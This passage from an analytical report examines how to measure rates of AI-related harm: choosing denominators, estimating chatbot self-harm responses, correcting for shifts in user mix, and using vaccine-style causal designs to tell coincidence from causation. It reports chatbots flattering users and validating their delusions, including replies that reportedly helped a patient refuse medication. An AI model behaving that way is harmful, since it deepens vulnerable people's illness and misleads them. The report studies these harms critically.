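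Suppose a hospital records 30 injuries involving AI in one year, then installs software that recalculates every inpatient's risk of infection each hour, and records 36 such injuries the next year.

| Denominator | Amount, year one | Amount, year two | Injuries per million, year one | Injuries per million, year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 6 million | 12 million | 5 | 3 | −40% |
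| AI-assisted decisions | 300,000 | 300,000 | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Patient encounters | 60,000 | 66,000 | 500 | 545 | +9% |

The software's vendor could truthfully report a 40% fall in harm per output, even though more patients were harmed and AI-assisted decisions became more dangerous. Most of the six million extra outputs were background calculations that were unlikely to hurt anyone.

A good denominator grows only when there are more real opportunities for harm. If the harm is a wrong treatment after bad AI advice, the best denominator is the number of AI-assisted decisions. If a system adjusts an insulin pump without human approval, each output is an opportunity for harm, so the number of outputs would be better. For a patient who wants to know how risky a hospital visit is, the number of patient encounters is a suitable denominator.

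Hospitals can't always measure exposure in the most suitable unit. They can estimate the number of encounters from existing records, but as Santoro notes, this counts an encounter in which AI played a trivial part the same as one in which it drove the diagnosis. Most electronic health records don't flag which decisions AI informed, though better logging could fix this. A hospital stay can generate hundreds of outputs, and current systems don't keep enough documentation to trace an injury to one of them.

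### Users, conversations, messages and hours

Chatbot companies mostly publish numbers of users. OpenAI (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in March. By the end of September there were over 1.2 billion, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), which also reports more than 35 million weekly users for OpenAI's work products, ChatGPT Work and Codex. In early December the total was still "over 1.2 billion", including over 100 million paying users, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

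OpenAI announced "more than one billion active users" in a statement quoted by CTV News, but didn't say whether they were active weekly or monthly. A monthly count is at least as large as a weekly one, so a company that switched from counting weekly users to counting monthly users could report a lower rate of harm per user without changing its product.

A weekly user is anyone who opens the product at least once in the week. Someone who asks for one recipe counts as much as someone who talks to the chatbot for six hours a day. Each unit of use has a weakness of this kind:

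| Unit | Suited to measuring | Misleading when |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | The risk to a person who uses the product | People start using it for longer |
| Conversations | How often a session goes wrong | Some users keep one conversation going for months |
| Messages | How often a reply is bad | The product starts splitting its answers into several messages |
| Hours | Harms that build up with use, such as dependency | AI agents run for hours with nobody watching |

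The choice of exposure measure also affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI says ChatGPT has six times as many visits and sessions as the next-largest AI app, but its users spend only four times as much total time on it. If ChatGPT were involved in five times as many harms as that app, it would have 17% fewer harms per visit but 25% more per hour of use.

None of these units covers the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI measures their usage in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and in March it was processing more than 15 billion a minute. Tokens are a poor measure of opportunities for harm because a model that reasons at length before answering uses many more of them for the same question.

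### An estimate for chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues made the best public attempt so far to put an exposure figure under a chatbot harm. Their monitoring question on self-harm requires two counts: how many conversations US users have in search of support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how many of those get a bad response. No company publishes either number for the whole market, so they built both from partial sources:

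1. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which numbered 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025, and filled in the months between.
2. They took 18% of these users to be in the United States.
3. To include other chatbots, they divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms, which fell from about 75% to about 60%. This gave 34 million weekly US users at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025.
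4. They multiplied by 0.15%. That figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
5. They multiplied the resulting conversations by the share of responses that were bad, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

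For January 2024, the calculation runs

140 million × 0.18 / 0.75 ≈ 34 million users

34 million × 0.0015 ≈ 50,000 conversations a week

Adding up the weeks gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues publish only yearly totals, but their inputs imply roughly this split within 2025:

| Period | Relevant conversations | Share with a bad response | Conversations with a bad response |
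|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| 2025 in total | 12.3 million | 33% | 4.1 million |

Bad responses rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the rate fell from 0.60 to 0.33 per relevant conversation. This is the "mitigating" case mentioned earlier.

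### Where the decline comes from

The decline in the rate comes entirely from the percentages in step 5, so it is not a finding. If the share of bad responses had stayed at 60%, the 2025 rate would also have been 0.60, no matter how many people used chatbots. The exposure estimate only sets the weight given to each of the three percentages.

Those percentages rest on OpenAI's own tests. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standard in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the previous version. The failure rates were therefore 9% and 23%, close to the 8% and 20% that Mengesha and colleagues used. OpenAI chose conversations in which its models were likely to fail, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The estimate of 4 million bad responses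 is therefore probably too high.

OpenAI used the same written definitions of a good response to train the model and to grade it, so its scores could improve faster on the test than in real conversations. That would distort the trend, whereas exaggerating every model's failures equally would not. The definitions also leave room for judgement, and clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

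The same OpenAI page has a figure that is closer to what the estimate needs. As the company rolled out new safeguards and the improved model, it saw the rate of responses that fell short of its standard drop by an estimated 65%. The baseline for its reductions is the version of GPT-5 that it released on 15 August 2025, so the figure doesn't cover earlier models. If those had the same rate as the August version, and the rate was 65% lower from October, the average for 2025 would be

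(7.9 × 1 + 4.4 × 0.35) / 12.3 ≈ 0.77

times the 2024 rate. That is a fall of 23%, about half the 44% in the original estimate, and the number of bad responses would have more than doubled. The fall would be larger if the earlier models were worse than the August version. This calculation still relies on OpenAI's grading, but at least it reflects what users experienced.

The estimate also applies OpenAI's improvements to every company, which is another weakness. If ChatGPT had 60% of all use from August onwards and other chatbots kept responding badly in 60% of cases, there would have been 5.4 million bad responses in 2025, and the rate would have fallen only to 0.44. Character.AI, a service popular with teenagers, designs its chatbots to be engaging and agreeable, so we have little reason to assume that they improved as much as ChatGPT did.

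The 0.15% is a single estimate from October 2025, which Mengesha and colleagues apply to both years. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the figure was in 2024. If it was above 0.25%, perhaps because early users confided in chatbots more, there were more than 4 million bad responses in 2024 and the total fell in 2025. If it was 0.10%, the total rose 2.5-fold. OpenAI warns that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in how it measures them can change the result a lot. It also has to accept some false alarms from its detection system to catch enough real cases.

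Converting users to conversations is also rough, because a user in crisis may start five relevant conversations in a week and the estimate counts only one. OpenAI also reports that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, but that figure includes implicit signs, so it can't be used to check the 0.15%.

Mengesha and colleagues are open about most of these assumptions and give "mitigating" a probability of only 59%, with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating". These probabilities assume that each harm figure could be off by a factor of two and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5, independently of each other. But they calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a percentage, so an error in exposure carries over into harm and cancels out of the rate. The rate's uncertainty therefore comes from the share of bad responses, and the model has no separate term for it.

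Even a perfect version of this estimate would count bad replies rather than injuries. Whether chatbots cause suicides is a separate question.

Newer figures from OpenAI don't establish the trend. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%". This again comes from internal tests on hard cases, and the page doesn't give the starting level. A 50% improvement could be a rise in safe responses from 60% to 90%, which cuts bad responses by three-quarters, or from 40% to 60%, which cuts them by one-third. Applying the earlier 0.15% figure to 1.2 billion users would give 1.8 million people a week, but that is a guess because the page doesn't update the figure.

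### Rates from Anthropic's logs

Anthropic has a more reliable denominator because its researchers sampled conversations directly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form distorted beliefs, adopt moral judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check against human graders, more than 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one level of the human's.

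| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

The top row shows a rate of about 1 in 1,300 conversations, and most of those would be hazards under the OECD's definition. The other rows are closer to harm. They are minimum figures because most people who regret sending a message Claude wrote don't come back to say so.

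Claude's 0.076% and ChatGPT's 0.15% are not directly comparable, because they measure different problems and because the first is a share of conversations while the second is a share of weekly users. Someone who has ten conversations a week, with a 0.076% risk in each, faces a risk of about 0.76% a week.

The evidence for the trend is weaker than the evidence for the level. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so to study the past, Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They classified more than 500,000 of these from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The share with signs of actual disempowerment rose in the summer and fell towards the end of the period.

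People who rate conversations are not typical users, and their reasons for rating can change. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in one month. Of these, 900 are about coding errors, and 10 of the others are troubling. If a better model halves the coding errors, users might rate only 550 conversations the next month. If 10 are again troubling, the troubling share rises from 1% to 1.8%. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and also suggest that people may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their problems.

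Risky topics such as relationships became more common, but that can't explain the whole increase in the rate, because the rate also rose within those topics. The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the study doesn't attribute it to either model.

OpenAI's figures show bad responses becoming rarer in 2025, while Anthropic's show troubling conversations becoming more common. These findings don't contradict each other, because OpenAI measured how its models responded once a conversation had turned to suicide, and Anthropic measured how often rated conversations on any subject became risky. Anthropic could measure the trend much better by repeating the December sample every year than by using the ratings.

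### When the mix of users changes

An overall rate is an average across groups, weighted by how much each group uses the product. It can therefore fall because low-risk groups have joined. In this invented example, a chatbot spreads among adults while becoming more dangerous for teenagers:

| | Conversations, year one | Harms | Harms per million | Conversations, year two | Harms | Harms per million |
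|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 20 million | 400 | 20 | 30 million | 750 | 25 |
| Adults | 80 million | 160 | 2 | 370 million | 740 | 2 |
| Everyone | 100 million | 560 | 5.6 | 400 million | 1,490 | 3.7 |

The overall rate falls by a third, even though the rate among teenagers rises by a quarter and the rate among adults stays the same. This happens because teenagers, who have the higher rate, account for 20% of conversations in year one but only 7.5% in year two.

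Epidemiologists deal with this by standardising, which means applying each year's rates to the same mix of people. With the year-one mix of 20% teenagers and 80% adults, the rate for year two is

0.20 × 25 + 0.80 × 2 = 6.6 harms per million

That is 18% higher than the 5.6 of year one. The company only needs to count conversations and harms separately for each age group.

Something like this may have happened in the self-harm estimate. Character.AI grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025, a factor of 1.6, while estimated exposure across all chatbots tripled. Teenagers on such services may face a higher risk, but they had less influence on the average in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues treat all conversations as equivalent regardless of the user's age, but suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for character platforms.

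The mix of topics matters as much as the mix of people. In the December sample that Sharma and colleagues studied, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of use. If the rate were 0.5% for software and 3% for everything else, the overall rate would be 2%. If software then grew to 70% of conversations, the overall rate would drop to 1.25% even if no reply got better. Such a shift could well distort trends in 2026, because OpenAI's coding agent had over 2 million weekly users in March, five times as many as three months earlier.

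For a similar reason, Santoro wants health-care denominators broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of treatment. A hospital's average can improve while one group of patients does worse.

### Harms without a usable denominator

Nobody has counted the opportunities for some harms to occur. When police use facial recognition to identify a suspect, the natural denominator is the number of arrests that followed a match, but no public source gives that number. Mengesha and colleagues found that seven US federal agencies had run about 60,000 searches up to April 2023. State and local police, who do most of this work, have no systematic count of their searches.

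As a proxy for exposure, Mengesha and colleagues used the share of cities and other jurisdictions whose police use facial recognition. The share was 20% in a sample of 268 cities in 2020, and they extrapolated it to 25% in 2023 and 27% in 2024. This proxy misses how often each police force searches. Police searches on one commercial system doubled between 2023 and 2024. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, documented two wrongful arrests in each of those years, so wrongful arrests per jurisdiction using the technology fell by about 7%. If all searches had doubled, wrongful arrests per search would have fallen by 50%. Two cases a year are too few for either figure to mean much, and Mengesha and colleagues rightly declined to classify the trend.

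Hiring has the opposite problem, because adoption is almost complete. According to a Harvard Business School report that Santoro cites, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, and more than 90% of employers with such systems rely on them for initial screening. A denominator that counts companies can therefore hardly grow. If those companies let AI reject twice as many applicants, and twice as many people suffer discrimination as a result, the rate per company doubles while the rate per decision stays the same. Employers don't have to disclose how many decisions AI shapes, and vendors don't publish the number.

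The number of scam attempts is hard to measure, because scammers have no reason to disclose it and most people who ignore a fake investment video don't report it. About 249 million American adults are online, and that number has hardly changed since 2023, so victims per internet user will rise and fall with the number of victims. This rate is a good measure of the risk to the public, but it can't show whether each attempt has become more or less effective.

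Mengesha and colleagues think that attempts at deepfake investment fraud have probably grown faster than the number of victims, which they say would suggest that people are learning to recognise the scams. A falling success rate is weak evidence of that. If AI lets a gang send ten times as many messages, its number of victims can triple while its success rate per message falls by 70%. The rate may fall only because many of the extra messages go to people who would never have replied.

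### Judging a proxy

When direct counts are missing, analysts use a proxy, a quantity they hope rises and falls with exposure. An inaccurate proxy can still be useful. If harm has grown 1.5-fold, the rate of harm has fallen only if exposure has grown by more than that, so the analyst needs to know whether the proxy's error could be large enough to change the conclusion.

Abraham and colleagues estimated deepfake use very indirectly, through GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can bookmark a project by giving it a star. They added up the stars of eight major deepfake projects and halved each star's value every 24 months to allow for people who stop using the software. For driverless cars, they could use recorded miles in the same paper.

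Stars measure programmers' interest in a tool rather than its use. Many people who star a tool never run it, and one person with a single copy can make thousands of fake images. Stars also miss commercial apps and websites that make deepfakes for people who can't program. If users moved from the shared code to those apps, new stars would dwindle while use kept growing, and the harm rate would appear to rise.

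After adjusting for stars and media attention, Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months. The result held when they changed the half-life of a star's value to 6 or 12 months, but that test can't show whether stars track use. They acknowledge that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, rather than risk. The results therefore can't show whether deepfakes have become more or less harmful per use.

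Web traffic is a better proxy, because visiting a chatbot's website is a way of using it. It still misses phone apps and chatbots built into other products, such as Gemini in Google's search engine. The size of the error depends on how much habits differ between companies' users. Mengesha and colleagues needed ChatGPT's share of all chatbot use, which was a little over 60% in late 2025 based on web traffic. In March 2026, OpenAI said people spent four times as much time on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined, which would make its share 80%. Using that share lowers the estimate of weekly US users in December 2025 from 243 million to about 190 million.

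OpenAI's figure is also questionable. The same sentence says that people spend four times as much time on ChatGPT as on the next-largest app alone, and both statements can be true only if people spend almost no time on the remaining apps. But either choice still shows growth in chatbot use. Even with 190 million users at the end of 2025, weekly use in the United States had grown more than fivefold in two years. The proxy is good enough to show that exposure rose steeply, but not to compare ChatGPT's harm rate with a competitor's.

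## Deciding whether AI caused the harm

A company that counted every conversation and every injury among its users would still have to work out which injuries its product caused, because some would have happened anyway.

### Three claims about cause

"AI caused this" can mean that the person was using AI around the time of the harm, that AI contributed to the harm, or that the harm would not have happened without AI. The third is much harder to establish than the other two.

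*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case in which all three claims come up. A man in his 30s with no psychiatric history took a large amount of psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. For about a week afterwards, he barely slept and had long conversations with ChatGPT. Its replies affirmed his belief that he was having a spiritual awakening and played down the possibility that he was manic. In hospital he refused an antipsychotic and said the chatbot's advice had influenced him.

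AI was plainly present, and the man said it contributed to his refusing the drug. This doesn't establish whether he would have become psychotic without the chatbot. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

Incident trackers can lose these distinctions. The Danish search of psychiatric records found 38 patients with potentially harmful chatbot use, but Aarhus University stresses that it does not document a direct causal relationship. The OECD monitor's software labelled the same study an incident on the grounds that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides".

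Counting the harms in which AI was present is a poor way to track a trend. If half the population uses a chatbot in a given week, about half of that week's burglary victims will be chatbot users. As use spreads, AI will be present in more harms of every kind, including those it did nothing to cause.

### How many deaths to expect by coincidence

Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, give a provisional figure of 48,789 suicides for 2025. In a population of about 342 million, that is roughly 14 per 100,000. If a chatbot has 100 million American users whose risk is the same as everyone else's, and it has no effect on them, the number of suicides among its users each year will be

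100,000,000 × 14 / 100,000 = 14,000

That is 38 a day, and many of these people will have told the chatbot how they felt, because suicidal thoughts are common. CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* estimates that 14.3 million American adults seriously thought about suicide in 2024. Journalists could therefore publish a new distressing transcript every week for years even if chatbots had never caused a death.

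The same calculation doesn't rule out that chatbots cause deaths. If they caused 500 extra deaths a year, the total would be 14,500, and the number of published cases wouldn't reveal the difference. A transcript can be strong evidence that a chatbot contributed to a particular death, for instance if the chatbot discouraged the person from seeking help. But it can't show what that person would have done without the chatbot, and collecting more transcripts doesn't solve this problem.

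### The comparison used for vaccines

Vaccine regulators have the same difficulty whenever a country vaccinates millions of people within a few months. One of their tools is the observed-to-expected comparison, which Serradell, Fretta and colleagues (2025) explain in *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*. The analyst counts the cases of an illness that occur within a set time after vaccination, called the risk window. The expected number is

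people vaccinated × length of risk window × background rate

The background rate is how often the illness occurs in people who haven't had the vaccine. If the observed number is well above the expected number, the vaccine needs investigating.

Black, Eskola and colleagues (2009), in *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety*, did this calculation before that year's swine flu vaccinations. If 100 million Americans were vaccinated, at least 200 would develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, within six weeks by coincidence. The paper also describes a false alarm in Israel in 2006, when a flu vaccination campaign was interrupted after four people died within 24 hours of vaccination. All four were at high risk of sudden death because of their age and existing illnesses. Later analysis suggested that chance alone could have produced about 20 such deaths.

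The method raises many false alarms. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested it on outcomes that vaccines don't cause. Most analyses had false-positive rates between 20% and 100%, and adjusting for age and sex reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. Serradell and colleagues, who work for vaccine manufacturers, report that the method identified no new safety concerns about COVID-19 vaccines and was more useful for checking suspicions that had arisen in other ways.

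For chatbots and suicide, every part of the comparison is weaker, and the observed number is unknown. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reports 36 cases of psychiatric harm found in a news search. The news misses almost all suicides, so comparing 36 with an expected 14,000 would wrongly suggest that chatbots prevent almost every one.

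The risk window doesn't help either, because a vaccination happens on one day, while someone who uses a chatbot daily is always within a week of their last conversation.

The background rate has to come from suitable people and years. *RSV Vaccination Programme for Older Adults*, a Scottish study, considered three sets of background years because the pandemic might have distorted the usual rates of illness. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so rates from the years just before it might be distorted too. Chatbot users may also differ from the general population in ways that affect their risk.

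### When distressed people seek out chatbots

The most important difference is that people in distress may be more likely to use a chatbot. In this invented population, the chatbot has no effect on anyone:

| | Share of population | Suicides per 100,000 | Share who use the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in distress | 10% | 100 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 4.4 | 30% |

The suicide rate is 14 per 100,000 across the whole population, about 22 among users, and about 10 among non-users. Users are more than twice as likely to die by suicide, but only because more of them were in distress to begin with.

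Causation can also run in both directions. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it plausible that existing symptoms drive people to use chatbots heavily, and that this use then makes the symptoms worse. A study has to separate the effect of chatbot use on symptoms from the effect of symptoms on chatbot use.

### Study designs that could separate them

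In a cohort study, researchers follow users and non-users over time and compare how many come to harm. They need records of chatbot use that can be linked to health records, and good information about people's mental health beforehand. In the example above, comparing distressed users only with distressed non-users would correctly show no effect. But this works only if the researchers have measured distress well. A diagnosis from last year doesn't show who is having a terrible week, and those people may be the ones who talk to a chatbot all night.

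Because suicide is rare, a case–control study is cheaper. Researchers start with people who have died and compare their earlier chatbot use with that of similar people who are alive. If 240 of 400 people who died had confided in a chatbot, compared with 160 of 400 living people, the odds ratio is

(240 / 160) / (160 / 240) = 2.25

Researchers need equally good information about the people who died and the living people they are compared with, which is hard to get. A grieving family may search the dead person's phone for an explanation, but living people's phones rarely get such a search. The living group must also represent the population in which the deaths occurred. Choosing living people with similar levels of depression accounts for some of the difference in distress between the groups. However, if chatbots do harm by making people depressed, matching on depression also hides part of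 that harm.

A self-controlled case series compares each person with themselves at other times, so lasting differences between people, such as a difficult childhood, cancel out. Researchers need the dates of heavy chatbot use and of each crisis. Imagine 500 people who each went to hospital once for self-harm during a year, and who each had four weeks of heavy use. If 100 of the visits fell in heavy-use weeks, the rates are

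100 / (500 × 4) = 5% per week of heavy use

400 / (500 × 48) = 1.7% per other week

The rate of crises is three times higher in weeks of heavy use, but this doesn't show that heavy use causes them. Losing a job, for example, can lead to both long conversations with an AI and a crisis in the same week.

The crisis can also change how much someone uses the chatbot afterwards. Vaccine researchers have a similar problem, because people who have just been ill may put off a vaccination. *Association between covid-19 vaccination, SARS-CoV-2 infection, and risk of immune mediated neurological events* dealt with it by treating the 21 days before vaccination separately. With chatbots, the change can last for months. Shah and Morrin's patient had a hospital care plan that said "no ChatGPT", so his low use afterwards was a result of the crisis. A death also ends the observation, so this design suits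 hospital visits better than suicides.

If a product such as a companion app reaches one region a year before another, researchers can also compare how much the self-harm rate changes in each. For instance, if the rate rises from 10.0 to 10.4 per 100,000 in the first region and from 12.0 to 12.1 in the second, the estimated effect is an increase of 0.3 per 100,000. This assumes that the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Companies would have to disclose launch dates and local use, and many chatbots reach most of the world at once, which leaves few regions to compare.

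A sudden change to a product could serve the same purpose, but only if nothing else changes at the same time. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. It also gave ChatGPT memory across conversations that month, so either change could have caused a rise in psychiatric admissions that spring.

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems because researchers assign the chatbot at random, so distressed people end up in both groups. But trials must be very large to detect changes in rare outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the suicide rate from 14 to 28 per 100,000, researchers would need about 168,000 people in each group for a year. They also couldn't ethically assign suicidal people to a product they believed was dangerous. Trials can instead measure more common outcomes, such as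 loneliness, or compare a chatbot's current version with one that researchers expect to be safer. A company that already releases new versions to a random fraction of its users would mainly need to add data on health outcomes to run the second kind of trial.

If a good study found that chatbot use doubled the suicide rate, half of the suicides among users would be excess deaths. If chatbot use raised the rate by 10%, about 9% would be. The study could not identify which deaths were excess in either case.

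### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest collection of detailed accounts, 185 responses to an online form run by the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them. Of these, 95 came from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. A pair of clinically experienced raters read each account.

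The raters found delusional beliefs in 102 of the 185 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. More than half of all the accounts described social isolation, and four second-hand accounts described a death by suicide. Morrin and colleagues decline to estimate how common such harm is or to say whether chatbots caused it, because the reports are unverified and come from people who wanted to report harm. They present the results as an early safety signal.

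The most common delusional theme, that the AI was conscious, appeared in 47 of the 102 accounts. But the form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had said this, which probably raised the number. Raters agreed only moderately on whether someone was delusional, with a kappa of 0.52.

In most accounts that gave a start date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that this peak followed the changes to ChatGPT that April, but that it may simply reflect growing use. The peak could also result from when the form was open, which was August 2025 to February 2026. Harms from 2023 were already old by then, and people whose troubles began in the final winter had little time to recognise and report them before the form closed.

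Chung and colleagues' news search found that public cases are poorly documented. Their 36 cases came from 71 articles. Of the 61 articles with complete information on evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one cited police or medical documentation. Suicide was the outcome in 57% of the articles with complete information on severity, but this percentage counts articles rather than people, so a death reported in ten articles counts ten times.

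*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) gives a firmer count from medical records. The researchers searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and identified 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. They counted only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, so the share among people with psychosis must be higher.

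Bergson and colleagues also judged what part the chatbot had played in each case:

| Role of the chatbot | Patients |
|---|---|
| Amplifier: it worsened existing symptoms | 18 |
| Object: the delusion was about the AI | 6 |
| Catalyst: it set off symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| None of these | 1 |

By this reading, the chatbot may have been necessary for the illness in only three cases, though in others it could have been necessary for a particular relapse or hospital stay. In the "object" group, the technology may have supplied only the content of the delusion. A patient who would once have believed that the radio was sending messages might now believe the same of a chatbot.

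Of the 28 cases, 24 (86%) date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, a period that makes up 57% of the time the study covers. Bergson and colleagues mention the model's known sycophancy but say their design can't establish causation. The number of people using ChatGPT also grew several-fold over those months, which could explain the increase by itself.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion chatbot platform Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and this continued use was associated with lower well-being. The effect was small. Early use that was one standard deviation higher corresponded, through later use, to well-being that was 0.03 standard deviations lower. Early use had no significant direct link with later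 well-being.

Zhang and colleagues adjusted for well-being at the start, but they measured later chatbot use, time spent with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey. Some participants might therefore have withdrawn from friends and turned to the chatbot because they had become unhappy during the year, rather than becoming unhappy because they used it. The study had no group of non-users, and almost two-thirds of the original participants were missing from the second survey. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes a similar pattern in studies by OpenAI and MIT, in which heavy use was associated with loneliness and dependence, mostly among the most isolated participants.

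Trials have been small and short. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence against assuming that companion apps are unusually addictive for everyone, but such a trial is too small and short to measure an effect on suicide, since the expected number of suicides among 183 people in 21 days is 0.0015 at the national rate.

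This evidence makes it likely that chatbots have made some people's delusions worse. The accounts are detailed, some include transcripts, and flattering replies could plausibly have this effect. None of these studies can estimate how many cases of psychosis or suicide would not have occurred without chatbots.

### What national suicide statistics can show

National statistics avoid the problem of self-selected cases because they include nearly every recorded death. The age-adjusted rates for 2018 to 2023 below come from the CDC's *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group*, and the 2024 rate comes from *Suicide Deaths* by KFF, an American health-policy research organisation.

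| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides per 100,000 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 14.1 | 14.2 | 14.1 | 13.7 |

The US suicide rate fell slightly as chatbot use grew rapidly, and the number of deaths barely changed, from 48,824 in 2024 to 48,789 in 2025. This doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because other factors may have lowered the rate. KFF suggests the 988 crisis line, better access to benefits and distance from the pandemic, and any of these could have masked an increase from chatbots. The rate also fell by 5% between 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

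A small effect on suicides would not be detectable in the national total. Even if nothing affecting suicide changed, chance alone could make the totals for two years differ by about 600 deaths. A product that caused 300 deaths a year would be a scandal, but that variation would hide its effect.

The statistics can still make very large effects implausible. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots responded badly in about 4 million American conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025. If one in 1,000 of those conversations had led to a death that would not otherwise have happened, chatbots would have caused about 4,000 suicides. Suicides from all other causes would then have had to fall by almost 10% since 2022 to produce the recorded total. That is possible, but such a large fall would need an explanation.

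Breaking the figures down by age gives more detail but also more chances to be misled. *Suicide rate falls slightly in 2024* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2025) reports a significant decline among people aged 25 to 34. Many people of that age use chatbots, but the timing is the only evidence for crediting chatbots with the decline.

Critics could make the opposite mistake with data on emergency visits. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, found that such visits by American 12- to 17-year-olds fell from 99.6 per 10,000 emergency visits in 2021 to 73.3 in 2024, then rose to 78.9 in 2025. The rate rose by almost 8% from 2024 to 2025, but the monthly number of these visits rose by only 2%, from 3,225 to 3,295. Most of the increase in the rate came from a 5% fall in teenagers' emergency visits for all reasons.

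### Fraud that would have happened anyway

In cases of misuse, a criminal chose to do the harm, but AI can still affect how many people become victims and how much they lose. Here too, one of the three claims about cause can be true while another is false, and the presence of AI is an especially poor guide to whether it caused the harm.

A gang might advertise a bogus investment with an AI-generated video of a celebrity. The scam clearly uses AI, but if the gang would have taken the same victims' money with a doctored photograph, AI added nothing to the harm.

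Suppose a gang sends personal messages by hand. Each attempt costs $2 in labour, one in 1,000 succeeds, and a success brings in $1,500. Average income is $1.50 per attempt, so the scheme loses money and the gang drops it. If a language model cuts the cost to 20 cents, the same scheme becomes profitable. Its victims then lose money because of AI, but they may see only an ordinary email and so have no reason to mention AI to the FBI.

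An analyst therefore needs to estimate how much fraud there would have been without AI. If gangs defrauded 1,000 people a year before adopting AI and 1,400 afterwards, and nothing else changed, AI's net harm is 400 more victims a year, but the number of frauds involving AI could be anything up to 1,400. As ordinary office software comes to include AI, that number will approach the total for all fraud, even if criminals do no more damage than before.

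Measuring total fraud, whatever tools the criminals used, avoids having to detect AI in each case. But faster payment systems or a police crackdown can also change the total, so researchers need something to compare it with, such as a type of fraud that AI does little to make cheaper. That comparison fails if criminals switch from this type to one that AI does make cheaper, since AI would then appear to have increased fraud overall even if the total had stayed the same.

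### Counting the harm avoided

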